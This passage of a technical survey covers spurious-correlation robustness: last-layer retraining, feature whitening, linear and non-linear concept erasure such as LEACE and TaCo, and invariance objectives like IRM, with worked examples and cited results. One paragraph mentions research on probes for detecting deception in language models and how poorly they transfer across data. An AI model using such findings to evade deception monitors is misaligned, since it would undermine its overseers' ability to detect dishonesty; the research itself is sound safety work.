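In the experiments above, every group in the test data also appears in the data used to fit the new head. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether ERM features also suffice for a domain the featuriser has never seen. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 by ERM on several training domains and froze its features. They then "cheated" by fitting a linear head on data from both the training domains and the test domain, and evaluated it on held-out images from the test domain.

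This head beat the best methods of the time by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a whole network trained with the same access to the test domain, and sometimes did better, although on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. To check whether a linear classifier would do this well on any large set of features, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a head with the same access on the pretrained features, before any fine-tuning. It did not perform well, so fine-tuning by ERM must have made the features more useful, even for the unseen domain.

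This result probably differs from the 88.2% on Waterbirds because pretraining on ImageNet provides good features for bird photographs but less suitable ones for some of the domains in this experiment.

The experiment shows that a good head exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it without data from the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the head, and proposed an objective called DARE for fitting one from the training domains alone. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in language models, where probes for deception worked well on one kind of data but unreliably on others. The researchers split the model's activations into principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which they vary, and searched for a subset that transferred. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components,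 a probe trained only on the source data nearly matched one trained on the target data. But the search used target labels. Without any target data, a language model acting as judge could only partly recover the right components.

Other recent work on language models gives mixed results. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes on embeddings from Qwen models to predict how well language learners write. Performance fell by 37.9% on a different collection of texts, which the researchers attribute to cues such as language and topic. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On the 220 test requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on words, word sequences or sentence embeddings. Linear probes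 on a large model can therefore sometimes work despite misleading cues. Both studies probed models pretrained for other purposes, so neither tests what a network learns when its own training labels are correlated with a shortcut.

### The data behind the new head

Earlier studies had reported gains from refitting the head on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set, although a head fitted to data with the original shortcut would be expected to learn it again. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training set and the head's held-out set. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it made results worse when the held-out set was less balanced.

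The earlier gains came from balancing the groups indirectly. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), for example, needs no group labels to fit the head. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. The network does worst on examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong class, so this mostly increases the weight of minority examples. Equalising the classes can have a similar effect. In MultiNLI the classes are already equal, and on that dataset plain ERM did better than every version of last-layer retraining that Hill and colleagues tried without group balancing.

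The same experiments support the claim that ERM features are good enough. A new head fitted at a given group ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio, and the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The imbalance during the first stage had therefore done little damage to the features. However, these networks were pretrained, like those in the 2022 results, so the evidence has the same weakness.

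### When ERM makes the features worse

The standard benchmarks also favour ERM in how reliably each feature predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label exactly, while the background doesn't match the label in 5% of training pictures. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that this is why a new linear classifier works so well on this dataset. They call the error in the bird's relationship to the label core noise and the error in the background's relationship spurious noise, and show that ERM learns the core feature well only if core noise is lower than spurious noise.

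Their theory concerns a network with two linear layers, trained with squared error on unlimited data. In training, the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_core², and the shortcut equals the label plus noise of variance η_spu². The training loss is lowest when the network gives the core signal the weight

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the shortcut the weight 1 − α. At test time the shortcut contains only its noise.

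In the simplest case, the network has a single feature that mixes the core and spurious signals in proportions α and 1 − α. A new head can rescale this mixture but cannot separate the two signals. Restoring the core signal to full strength means dividing by α, which leaves the spurious noise multiplied by (1 − α)/α = η_core²/η_spu². If the core signal has variance 1, the core noise 0.1 and the spurious noise 0.4, then α is 0.8 and the best new head has an error 1.24 times the lowest possible. Swapping the two noise levels lowers α to 0.2 and raises the error to 2.5 times the lowest possible.

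With several features, the error of a new linear classifier depends on whether training keeps the core and spurious signals separate. When it does, Ye and colleagues prove that after long training the error is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the minimum. When the signals are mixed, they prove a lower bound on the error that can be far above the minimum. The separate subnetworks that Qiu and colleagues found would be easier to correct than mixed features, because a new classifier could ignore the shortcut neurons.

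To test the theory on images, Ye and colleagues flipped some labels to vary the core noise, then trained new linear classifiers on the pretrained features and on the features after ERM. On stacked images of digits and photographs, the effect of ERM ranged from a gain of 6.7 points when the core noise was low to a loss of 12 points when it was high. On Waterbirds, ERM helped by 1.8 points with correct labels but was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the 5% noise for the background. At 10% core noise, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on the pretrained features and 87.6% after ERM. (The groups here depend only on the background, so these scores are not comparable with DFR's.) On CelebA, ERM still helped, but its benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

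Freeze then Train keeps some features that the labels cannot affect. It computes the main principal components of the pretrained features, freezes them as a quarter of the final feature set, and trains the rest by ERM. On Waterbirds this gave 94.5% with correct labels and 92.4% at 10% core noise. Plain ERM was slightly better with correct labels, at 95.0%, and the untouched pretrained features were slightly better under heavy noise. The method is therefore a compromise between the two, and it depends on a pretrained model whose features already suit the task.

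The original ColoredMNIST task is an example of the unfavourable case, since colour predicts the label better than shape does. Noisy labels are also common outside benchmarks, so success on Waterbirds may poorly predict how well a new linear classifier would do in practice.

### Other failures of last-layer retraining

DFR has helped less on medical images than on bird photographs. In one set of chest X-rays, most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which serves as the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR rarely improved networks on this task, and they suggest that the original heads already weighted the features well. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy on medical data, but that the resulting classifiers remain susceptible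 to shortcuts.

Some biases lie in the learned features, so refitting the head only partly corrects them. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when an object's texture and shape conflict, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 21.4% of such images by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the head on images with scrambled textures. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%.

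Information can also become harder to separate just before the head, where a ResNet averages features over positions and so mixes the bird with its surroundings. A new head trained on the averaged features cannot reweight the positions. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces the average with learned attention weights over positions, so that the network can emphasise the regions that contain the core feature. This improved robustness on all the datasets tested.

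A new linear classifier can recover even less from features trained with other objectives. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, studied synthetic graphs in which a small part determines the label and a larger part is the shortcut. They trained features without labels, by maximising the information each graph's representation carried about its individual nodes. Most nodes belonged to the shortcut, so the features mainly encoded it. Even after reweighting, test accuracy stayed below 40%, well under the result for ERM features.

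### Whitening the features before fitting the head

DFR needs group labels for at least a small dataset. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that does not need group labels. It targets a linear head's tendency to prefer directions in which the features vary a lot.

Let the centred features Φ have principal directions u₁, …, u_r with variances λ₁, …, λ_r. Whitening replaces the features with

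z_k = (u_k·Φ) / √λ_k,

which are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. A head w on the original features gives the same output as a head on the whitened features with weights v_k = √λ_k · (u_k·w). Its squared length in the original coordinates is

‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

The max-margin classifier keeps its weight vector as short as it can. Using direction k with strength v_k adds v_k²/λ_k to the squared length, where λ_k is the variance along that direction. At equal strength, a direction with variance 16 therefore adds one-sixteenth as much as a direction with variance 1. If the background varies more than the bird, the classifier will use the background wherever it can. After whitening, the squared length is Σ v_k², so all directions add the same amount at equal strength.

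Hill and colleagues found that a head trained by SGD was still some way from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The argument does not depend on reaching that solution, because the common penalty τ‖w‖² on a logistic regression contains the same sum of squared weights. Holstege and colleagues used this kind of penalised head in their experiments. They show that for a linear head on centred features, spectral decoupling (Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs) with a target output of zero amounts to whitening the features and then applying the penalty τ‖w‖².

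On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Standardisation, which gives each feature variance 1 but leaves the features correlated, lowered it by 10.1 points. Whitening also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but it made no significant difference on MultiNLI with features from the language model BERT. The results were similar with two newer models, a DINO vision transformer and DeBERTa-v3, except that standardisation did as well as whitening on CelebA.

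An earlier experiment supports the idea that high-variance directions carry the background in Waterbirds. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, fitted heads to a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on the dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% with all the features and 51.3% with only the 20 components with the most variance. A head fitted to pictures with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so a large part of the problem was which existing features the head used. Keeping only the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird gave only 67.7%, because many neurons mixed bird and background. A learned linear transformation separated the two much better, but it required background labels.

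On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is not a high-variance direction, whitening made the head rely on directions with less variance, as intended, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them for some correct answers.

Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved both on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds gain for DFR may be partly due to a shortage of data. In the version of the dataset that Holstege and colleagues used, only 13 of the 1,199 validation pictures show a waterbird on land, so a balanced set without repeats contains at most 52 pictures. With so few examples for 2,048 features, the penalty largely determines which directions the head uses.

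Dividing by small variances magnifies noise, most severely when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening, although the adjustment made no significant difference on the three benchmarks.

Whitening cannot fix two of the earlier linear examples. In one, the shortcut always agrees with the label, so every training example lies on a single line through (1, 4). Whitening can rescale only that direction, so the core feature and the shortcut keep their 1 to 4 ratio. In the other, which has private coordinates, the head used the shortcut for the majority and memorised the minority. With more coordinates than examples, the max-margin head after whitening is the smallest one that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. This was already true of the original head, so whitening leaves it unchanged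 and it still fails on new minority examples.

Holstege and colleagues prove that, in a synthetic task with many noise coordinates, the whitened head comes to depend mostly on the core feature. At the settings of their simulations, their formula gives contributions of 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut. However, their proof assumes that the number of examples grows without limit, which makes memorisation difficult even without whitening.

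Whitening also cannot restore a feature that the network never learned. Every head on the whitened features corresponds to a head on the original ones, so whitening changes which head the fitting procedure selects but adds no information. If a featuriser trained with a perfect digit shortcut gives cars and trucks the same features, their whitened features are also the same. If their features differ slightly, whitening magnifies that difference and the noise in the same direction by the same factor.

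## Non-linear dependence that linear removal leaves in the features

Whitening rescales the features but keeps all their information. Other corrections for frozen features delete or realign the directions that carry the shortcut, to stop a new head from relying on it. The best-known ones use averages and covariances, which capture only some of the ways features can depend on a spurious attribute such as the background or hospital. Any other dependence stays in the features, and a small non-linear probe can often detect it.

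### Removing covariance with an attribute

Linear concept erasure needs labels for the unwanted attribute, such as the background of each picture. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), the procedure behind *Amnesic Probing*, fits a linear probe for the attribute and then removes the direction the probe uses. If the probe's weight vector v has length 1, the features Φ become

Φ − (v·Φ)v

A second probe may find the attribute in another direction, so INLP repeats both steps, often dozens of times.

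Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace this loop with a single formula. Their goal is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss or squared error. They prove that features have this property exactly when each feature's average is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently when every feature has zero covariance with the attribute.

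Let μ be the average of the features, Σ their covariance matrix and c the vector of their covariances with a two-valued attribute a. If Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces Φ with

r(Φ) = Φ − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(Φ − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

The term in square brackets is the least-squares prediction of a's deviation from its average. LEACE subtracts the part of the features that varies with this prediction. Among all maps of the form PΦ + b that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE changes the features least in mean squared distance.

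LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase information about 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds. After INLP, a probe could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

### Aligning environments

Without attribute labels, a correction can compare environments instead. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, assume that the observed features are a fixed linear mixture of core factors z_c and shortcut factors z_s:

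Φ = A·z_c + B·z_s

Given the label, the core factors have the same normal distribution in every environment, while the mean and variance of the shortcut factors can differ between environments. The mean feature vector of a class in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e. Only the second term depends on e, so the class means differ between environments only along shortcut directions.

ISR-Mean computes the average features of one class in each environment, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages vary, and discards those directions. It then fits an ordinary linear classifier to the rest. In the two nature reserves, background and bird match 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If water counts as +1 and land as −1, the average background of waterbird pictures is 0.8 in the first reserve and 0.6 in the second, while the average core feature is the same in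 both. Subtracting one reserve's average from the other's therefore isolates the background.

With unlimited data and d_s shortcut factors, ISR-Mean provably finds the best classifier that uses only core factors if at least d_s + 1 environments have sufficiently different averages. ISR-Cov compares covariances within a class, which equal σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ under this model. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's leaves a multiple of BBᵀ, so ISR-Cov needs only two environments with different shortcut variances. Wang and colleagues found that applying ISR-Mean to the features of trained networks consistently raised worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and one text dataset.

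Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), the method Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed after their experiment with access to the test domain, does not discard any directions. It whitens each domain separately and fits one head β to all of them:

minimise over β: Σ_e E_e[ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)Φ, y)]

subject to: softmax(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every domain e

Here μ_e and Σ_e are the mean and covariance of the features in domain e, and k is the number of classes. The constraint makes the head assign every class probability 1/k at each domain's mean, so that mean does not affect predictions. This matters because the mean of an unseen domain is unknown. The test covariance is also unknown, so DARE whitens test features with the average of the training domains' whitening matrices, which was close to the right adjustment on the benchmarks.

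Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error over a particular set of test domains, provided the guess at the test covariance is close enough. These domains may change by any amount in directions that already vary between training domains, but only by a limited amount in new directions. In experiments on fine-tuned features, DARE matched or outperformed earlier methods.

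ISR and DARE both assume that the featuriser has already removed the non-linearity, so that the learned features are a linear transformation of the true factors. Rosenfeld and colleagues justify this by the success of linear heads fitted with access to the test domain. That success shows that the label is nearly linear in the features, but not that the background or the domain is.

### A shortcut that averages and covariances miss

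Suppose z₁ and z₂ are two independent learned features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The background is a = z₁z₂, so it is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. Both features average zero on either background, so their covariance with a is zero and LEACE and INLP have nothing to remove. A quadratic probe that computes z₁z₂ still recovers the background exactly.

As in the earlier example with one feature, a linear rule chosen by hand can still be right three quarters of the time. Here the rule predicts +1 only when both features are +1. Linear guardedness allows this because it covers convex losses rather than accuracy.

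Covariances can reveal this shortcut. If the background matches the label at the rates in the two reserves, the covariance of z₁ and z₂ among waterbirds is 0.8 in one reserve and 0.6 in the other, a difference that ISR-Cov can use. But if we add a third independent feature and let a = z₁z₂z₃, any two of the features are still independent for either value of a. All averages and covariances are then the same for both backgrounds, and for each class in every environment.

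| Background | LEACE and INLP | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = z₁ | detect it | detects it | detects it |
| a = z₁z₂ | miss it | misses it | detects it |
| a = z₁z₂z₃ | miss it | misses it | misses it |

DARE changes nothing here either, because the three features already have average zero, variance 1 and no correlation in every domain.

If this background agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, a non-linear head that computes z₁z₂z₃ has 90% accuracy in training and 10% in an environment where the relation reverses, with or without these corrections.

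### When the remaining dependence does harm

A linear head can't use the parity shortcut. Each of the three features is uncorrelated with the label, so the best linear head gives them zero weight, even when a core feature is also available. A head with a hidden layer can compute their product, as can any later layers of the network. Further fine-tuning can turn the product into an ordinary linear feature. Belrose and colleagues also point out that stacking one classifier on the output probabilities of another can bring back erased information.

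The main risk comes from layers trained after the erasure, rather than from later layers that stay frozen. Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas deleting random directions left it at 0.69. The existing layers evidently could not replace the missing linear information with whatever non-linear traces remained.

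There is also an argument that ERM should leave little non-linear information about a label-predictive shortcut in the last layer. A linear head's output is f = w·Φ, so

E[f | a = +1] − E[f | a = −1] = w·(E[Φ | a = +1] − E[Φ | a = −1])

If the background shifts the average output towards one class, the average features must differ between backgrounds, and a linear probe can detect that difference. ERM therefore favours encoding a useful shortcut linearly, but this does not apply to an environment that does not help predict the label, such as the hospital a slide came from. Earlier layers need not encode even a useful shortcut linearly, because more non-linear processing follows. If this argument is right, linear erasure should leave non-linear information mainly about such environments and in earlier layers.

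The equation shows only that part of the dependence is linear. Suppose two ReLU neurons both detect water. Each outputs 0 on land and 1 plus a little noise of its own on water. Their average outputs differ between backgrounds along the direction of their sum, so LEACE removes the sum and keeps the difference between the two outputs. This difference is always 0 on land and almost never 0 on water, so a non-linear probe can still identify every background. Repeated features make this worse because LEACE removes only one direction for a binary attribute, however many noisy copies of the shortcut the network holds.

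Experiments on language models also suggest that non-linear information about a shortcut survives in the last layer. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained four language models to predict occupations from online biographies. Gender is a possible shortcut in this task because many occupations are heavily male or heavily female. When applied to the features before the last layer, LEACE and another linear method, RLACE, hid gender from linear classifiers, but a small fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) could still recover it.

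If training on the task made such information linear, fine-tuned features should be easier to clean than frozen pretrained ones. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report how far above chance non-linear probes remained after the best earlier erasure method:

| Dataset (attribute to erase) | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
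|---|---|---|
| Tweets, whether they mention a user (race) | 12 points | 12 points |
| Tweets, sentiment (race) | 13 points | 9 points |
| Biographies, profession (gender) | 14 points | 8 points |

Unwanted information was no easier to remove from fine-tuned features on any of the three tasks. This comparison is confounded because methods could use the task labels only in the fine-tuned runs, and because pretraining may account for much of the non-linear information. A better test would train networks from scratch with two planted attributes, only one of which predicts the label. Applying linear erasure at each layer and then fitting non-linear probes would show whether less information about the label-predictive attribute remains in the last layer.

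### What non-linear probes recover after linear erasure

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements. They applied LEACE to the features of four general-purpose image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to erase. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, which ranges from 0.5 at chance to 1 for a perfect probe.

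| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| MLP, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges cover the four models. The result in the first row follows from the mathematics of LEACE, so it is not evidence about new data. On new data, the estimated covariances are slightly wrong, so a little linear information remains. The MLP result shows how much information about the attribute lies outside the one direction that LEACE removes.

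These models had never trained on CelebA's labels, so the experiment measures what linear erasure leaves in general-purpose features, not how much of the non-linear information ERM would have created or removed. The experiment was also motivated by privacy, where erasure fails if any of the information can be recovered, whereas for robustness the remaining information matters only if a later classifier uses it.

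### Erasing non-linear dependence

One extension is to compute non-linear functions of the features and apply linear erasure to the results. Kernel methods do this implicitly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that this hides gender fairly well from classifiers that use the same kernel, but that MLPs and classifiers with other kernels still recover it.

In the parity example, a quadratic kernel adds products of pairs such as z₁z₂, so linear erasure can remove a background that equals z₁z₂. If the background is z₁z₂z₃, it has no covariance with any single feature or any product of two, so the quadratic method does not remove it. An MLP can still recover it by multiplying the feature z₁z₂ by z₃. More generally, Akbari and colleagues point out that kernel erasure protects only against classifiers that are linear in that kernel's feature space.

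TaCo, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, deletes whole components instead. It has four steps:

1. Reduce the last-layer features to 20 components, for instance by principal component analysis.
2. Measure how strongly each component affects a non-linear gender classifier and the occupation classifier, by perturbing it and recording how much the outputs vary.
3. Delete the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation.
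4. Train a new occupation classifier on the rest.

For a similar loss of occupation accuracy, MLPs predicted gender less accurately after TaCo than after INLP, RLACE or LEACE. The TaCo paper argues that no model can recover deleted information. This is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones may still carry gender, and the paper acknowledges that a single component can encode both gender and occupation. Reducing hundreds of features to 20 components also discards a lot of information before the targeted deletion begins.

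More recent methods try to make the whole distribution of the features the same for every value of the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection onto r dimensions that brings the feature distributions of the two attribute groups as close as possible. It measures closeness by comparing the distributions' averages in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, where two distributions have the same average only if they are identical. Running LEACE before LEOPARD worked better, because LEOPARD alone had difficulty removing strong linear signals.

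Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a sequence of non-linear encoders. Each encoder lowers a measure of dependence called HSIC, which adds up the squared covariances between non-linear functions of the features and of the attribute. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent. The training objective also rewards each encoder for preserving information about the original features and, if available, the task labels.

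Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also penalise HSIC but preserve information differently. An encoder e turns the features into an erased version, and a decoder d must reconstruct the original from that version together with the attribute:

loss = average of ‖Φ − d(e(Φ), a)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(Φ), a)

Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder can drop it without harming the reconstruction.

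Researchers have tested several of these methods on gender in biographies, using frozen BERT features and 28 professions. Always guessing the more common gender is correct for 53.5% of the biographies in the version of the dataset that Saillenfest and Lemberger used.

| Method | Gender accuracy of a non-linear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with r = 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
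| LEACE, then LEOPARD with r = 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the others from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Within the second group, the autoencoder, which did not use profession labels, kept 13 points more profession accuracy than the better version of Obliviator. Non-linear erasure therefore no longer has to destroy most of the useful information, although every method in the table lost some.

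Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced profession accuracy much less on features from the larger model DeepSeek-LLM-7B, especially when it could use profession labels. They conclude that part of this loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, rather than a necessary link between the two.

An attribute may remain in the features even when a probe's score is low. Simai and colleagues prove that their erased features contain no information about the attribute and keep everything else, but the proof requires perfect reconstruction and exact independence. They also assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. A spurious correlation violates that assumption, because the bird and the background are associated in the training data. In their simulations, small violations did little harm.

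Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing an attribute so that no non-linear probe can recover it is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the features could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and no practical probe would find it.

### How removal can damage the core feature

Erasure can also remove task information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study features that fall into two separate sets, one for the task and one for the unwanted attribute. They prove that even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly, a max-margin probe for the attribute also puts weight on task features if those features separate the attribute's classes on the examples closest to the probe's boundary.

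Suppose the gender feature in those closest examples is +1 or −1, the profession feature is +0.75 or −0.75, and the two always have the same sign. Scaled to length 1, the max-margin probe then has a weight of 0.8 on gender and 0.6 on profession, so INLP removes a direction that mixes the two. Now consider two other people who both have a profession feature of 0.5, but whose gender features are 2 and −2. After one projection, their profession features are −0.64 and 1.28, respectively. A classifier that used only the profession feature would have treated them alike before the projection, but now classifies them differently because of their gender.

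Later rounds cannot reverse this mixing, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can reduce all the features to zero. In their experiments on a synthetic task and three text tasks, INLP removed more task information as the correlation between the label and the attribute grew, until the task classifier did no better than guessing. This is a serious problem for removing shortcuts, because shortcuts are by definition correlated with the label in training.

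LEACE avoids the max-margin probe, but the correlation still affects it. Suppose one feature is the bird, y, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other is the background a, which agrees with y 90% of the time. Both are balanced between +1 and −1. The bird feature has a covariance of 0.8 with the background, simply because bird and background usually match. LEACE leaves a single useful feature,

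bird feature − 0.8a

Without noise, the bird feature after LEACE equals 0.2 for a waterbird on water and 1.8 for a waterbird on land. It has zero covariance with the background overall, as intended, but majority examples now lie very close to the class boundary. A classifier that uses only the original bird feature is right 97.7% of the time. After LEACE, the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, with 65.5% accuracy on the majority and almost 100% on the minority.

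The background also remains linearly readable within each class, since 0.2 and 1.8 are easy to tell apart. He et al. prove that when label and attribute are associated, features with no overall linear relation to the attribute must have one within at least one class if they keep any linear information about the label.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) shows that LEACE and a newer method, SPLINCE, both constrain covariances. SPLINCE also requires the features' covariance with the label to stay the same, so it keeps linear information about the label, and the result of He and colleagues applies to it too.

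This within-class information may explain why refitting a head can bring bias back. On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of women and of men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after LEACE. It rose to 0.158 when they refitted the linear head on the erased features, so linear erasure does not fully prevent bias even in a linear head.

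He and colleagues found the same pattern as in the bird example in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest drain. About 88% of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a drain, which follow the usual association, became harder to detect than those without one. The AUROC of an MLP fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information remained in non-linear form.

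### The 60% limit and independence within classes

Perfect erasure of a shortcut would also limit accuracy. Suppose label and background are both balanced and agree 90% of the time, and the features are fully independent of the background. Any prediction ŷ made from these features is then independent of the background too, so it equals a half of the time. Whenever ŷ is correct, either it equals a or the background disagrees with the label. Therefore

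P(ŷ = y) ≤ P(ŷ = a) + P(a ≠ y) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

If the features are fully independent of the background, no head, linear or not, can exceed 60% accuracy on the training distribution. A perfect bird detector would score 100%, but its output is not independent of the background, since the background can be guessed from the bird with 90% accuracy. Full independence therefore forces the featuriser to damage the core feature. LEACE could reach 69% in the bird example because it removes only linear dependence.

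The limit on accuracy falls as the shortcut becomes more reliable. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race, inferred from dialect, was associated with sentiment in a set of tweets, and found that erasure reduced accuracy more when the association was stronger. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence in skewed samples. The limit may also contribute, and would do so even with perfect estimates. When race and sentiment match 80% of the time, features independent of race allow at most 70% accuracy on data with that skew.

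Independence within each class avoids the limit. It requires the features to have the same distribution on water and on land among waterbirds, and likewise among landbirds. A perfect bird detector meets this condition because it gives the same output for every bird in a class, so 100% accuracy is possible. Any head on such features is equally accurate on the majority and minority groups of a class, so its accuracy on that class stays the same if the background's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 10%, provided the images within each group are distributed as before.

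He and colleagues prove that when the label and attribute are associated and the features are fully independent of the attribute, no score computed from those features can both carry information about the label and be independent of the attribute within each class. Anyone removing a shortcut therefore has to choose between full independence and independence within classes, and the second is the better target for robustness.

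TC-LEACE removes the covariance between the features and the attribute within each class. In the bird example, only the background feature covaries with the background within a class, because the noise in the bird feature is unrelated to the background. TC-LEACE therefore leaves the bird feature unchanged and replaces the background feature with a multiple of the bird feature, which keeps accuracy at 97.7%. On the chest X-rays, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.865 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.731 after LEACE. On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped mainly with strongly associated pairs of attributes.

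Fitting this method requires labels for both the task and the attribute, and enough examples of each combination of the two. In the X-ray data, only about 100 training images showed a drain without a collapsed lung, which is very few for estimating a direction in a 768-dimensional feature space.

TC-LEACE is still a linear method, so it would leave the three-feature parity shortcut untouched. On the X-rays, probes given the diagnosis detected the drain with an AUROC of 0.767 after TC-LEACE, almost the same as the 0.771 after LEACE.

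## Training features to be invariant across environments

Erasing a shortcut or refitting a head starts with features already trained by ERM. Invariance objectives instead change the training to reward features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. If these objectives worked as intended, the featuriser would keep the core feature and drop both linear and non-linear forms of the shortcut.

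Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known of these objectives, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which is an optimisation problem with two levels:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other head on Φ has a lower loss than w

The first line minimises the total loss, as ERM does. The second restricts the features to those for which the same head is optimal in every environment. With the squared or logistic loss, this means examples with the same features must have the same average label in every environment.

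In the original ColoredMNIST task, with labels of +1 and −1, digits whose shape suggests +1 have an average label of 0.5 in both training environments. Digits whose colour suggests +1 have an average label of 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so no single head on a colour feature is optimal in both. IRM therefore selects a predictor that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape. The ERM solution relies on colour and is wrong 90% of the time at test, when the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

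The second level makes IRM hard to solve, because checking any featuriser means finding the best head for it in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ produces a single number that serves as the prediction:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second multiplies every output by a number w and measures whether moving w slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in environment e. This penalty is zero when making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM. A related objective, V-REx, instead penalises the variance of the losses R_e across environments.

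### How many environments the linear case needs

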